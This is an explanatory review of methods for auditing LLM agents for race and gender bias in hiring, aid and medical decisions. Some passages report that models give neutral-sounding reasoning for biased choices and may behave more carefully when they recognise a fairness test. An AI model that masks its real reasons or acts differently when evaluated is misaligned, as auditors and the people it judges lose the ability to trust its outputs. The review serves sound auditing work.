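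The results of a matched-pair test can depend as much on the question asked as on the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied by gender and by race or ethnicity. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The men's versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

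The résumés also differed in wording, so a man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". To separate the two effects, the researchers combined men's names, titles and pronouns with the women's wording, and the reverse, for 300 résumés. Men's wording raised the estimate in all eight cases they tested. Men's names, titles and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. They had no significant effect for GPT-4o-mini.

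A model could shortlist women more often and still suggest lower pay for them. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues that found this pattern within the same models. An auditor who tested only one of these decisions would miss the opposite bias in the other.

Results can also depend on whether selection helps or harms the person. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman, then swapped the gender labels and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for outcomes such as a promotion or a loan, and the man 51.3% of the time for outcomes such as a layoff or an eviction. A company whose agent both invites people and reports them should test the two actions separately.

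Adding realistic detail to a test can reveal bias that doesn't appear with a simple prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and found little bias in simple hiring tests. When they then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

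One possible reason is that a strict standard leaves more applicants near the threshold, where a small preference can change the decision. Heckman and Siegelman's objection to human studies implies that moving the threshold can also change the gap in other ways. Either way, the test should use the instructions the agent gets in practice.

Karvonen and Marks found neutral-sounding explanations for these choices in the models' written reasoning. The models also reacted to colleges, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college. To check whether race was the reason, they used a different set of examples to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black people from white people. When they set that pattern to a midpoint, the bias shrank. Auditors of open models can therefore run another kind of matched test, in which they keep the profile the same and change the model's internal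 representation of the person's group.

### Does ranking people reverse the bias?

Lukk proposed that question format explained much of the disagreement between studies. The FairFund-Bench test used 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several requests together and divided $10,000 among them. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests individually, but placed some groups lower when ranking requests side by side.

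The result also depended on how obvious the test was. The average gap by race was $36 when people in a set differed only in their names, and $121 when their stories differed too. Four people were sharing $10,000, so $121 is about 5% of an equal share. Lukk suggested that models behave more carefully when they can detect a bias test.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using profiles from AgentFairBench. None of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple tests.

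In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on a five-point scale, about half the gap that Lukk had found for aid. After adding more data, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as 0.067 places, the biggest in Lukk's study. They couldn't rule out a penalty that large in lending or medicine, where the test was less precise.

Vohra and Ravikiran's test also differed from Lukk's in allowing ties. A model that has to rank identical people must choose arbitrarily, and some of the original reversal may have come from that. When they reran Lukk's materials, both effects were in the original directions, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal may therefore be real for those aid requests, but it doesn't hold generally.

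In some of the study's tests, the models returned their decisions as function calls, the format agents use to operate tools. This made no detectable difference to the gaps.

### Ties, recognition and order

Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four profiles that were identical except for names from four racial groups, and the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied every set of profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have been giving equal ranks to equal qualifications rather than behaving well because they had spotted a fairness test. The same explanation could account for Lukk's $36 gap.

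When the models were asked afterwards to say in their own words what a request had been for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time if the profiles were identical, but 2% of the time if the profiles varied in quality. When the researchers instead offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked a fairness test for 70% of the varied sets, and for 74% of similar sets with no group difference. The list seems to have suggested the answer, so auditors should let the model answer freely.

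Varying the profiles makes a test harder to recognise, but the test can't show a group effect unless each group gets equally good profiles. Vohra and Ravikiran arranged this with Graeco-Latin squares. The table shows one such square, where 1 is the strongest profile and 4 the weakest.

| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
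| Set 2 | Hispanic, 2 | Asian, 1 | White, 4 | Black, 3 |
| Set 3 | Asian, 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Black, 1 | White, 2 |
| Set 4 | Black, 4 | White, 3 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 |

Across the four sets, each group appears once at each quality level and once in each position. No single set looks like a test of race, but the auditor can still compare the groups' average ranks.

An auditor who analyses only part of the data can easily lose the balance. In one of the researchers' own checks, a change in the wording of the instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points because the two groups in that smaller sample had different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

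The order in which candidates are listed needs the same care. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any race or gender effect they measured. In Rozado's study, models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time when the outcome was favourable. If an auditor always listed group A first, that preference alone would create a gap of 14.4 percentage points between the two groups' selection rates.

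The preference sometimes favours items later in the list. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that all four models they tested were more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Two of the models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for position and has to vary the order in every test.

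Balancing the order also removes a possible cause of real discrimination from the test, because a jobs site may list one group lower down. The auditor should run the seeded pool once in random order and once in the site's usual ranking, then compare the gap between groups in the two runs.

### Can the test find a bias that is there?

A test may find no discrimination because it is too weak to detect any. Morla and colleagues checked their software with a fake model that took 25 points off the scores of Black women, and the software detected the penalty. This shows the calculations work, but the penalty was about ten times the size of the gaps they found in real models.

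Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller gaps of 0.50 and 0.10 places in their medical rankings, and estimated them at 0.48 and 0.08. The second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the test could have missed a real bias of that size.

An auditor can do the same with an agent by giving one copy a hidden instruction to favour group A slightly, then checking whether the seeded pool reveals the bias. The auditor could also remove a year of experience from every profile in group B. If the agent's choices barely change, it may not be distinguishing between candidates well enough for the test to be useful.

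An audit can miss a small bias if the agent gives only a yes-or-no decision. In Roy and colleagues' study, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé, but it still shortlisted every version. If removing required qualifications doesn't change the decision, changing a name is unlikely to change it either. Asking for a score as well would give the auditor a better chance of detecting a small bias.

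### What a null result allows an auditor to say

Suppose an auditor replays a set of choices 400 times under each name, and the agent acts in 50% of runs for group A and 51% for group B. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, assuming the runs are independent. The true rate could therefore be as much as 6 points higher for group A or 8 points higher for group B. With 10,000 runs under each name, the margin would be 1.4 points.

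The auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would matter and report whether the test can rule it out. Young and Matthews did this with 17 models and fictional patients in pain. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. They could rule out differences in pain ratings of one point or more on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. They describe that result as no detected difference, not as proof that there was none.

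The result also applies only to the configuration tested. In the same study, the share of responses that gave a White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. The company should therefore repeat the test after each major update.

Averages can hide unusual cases too. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes in India, but one model scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results, so the gap could be noise. Rerunning that case a few hundred times would show whether the difference was noise.

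In all of these studies, the researchers supplied the applicants, patients or people asking for aid, and the model only judged them. A good result therefore doesn't show whether an agent's search terms, or its decision to stop after the first page, disadvantage a group. A seeded pool tests these steps too, but matched twins hide any gap caused by differences in how real people describe their work. So the auditor also needs to fill some test directories with realistic, unmatched profiles and compare how often the agent finds suitable people from each group.
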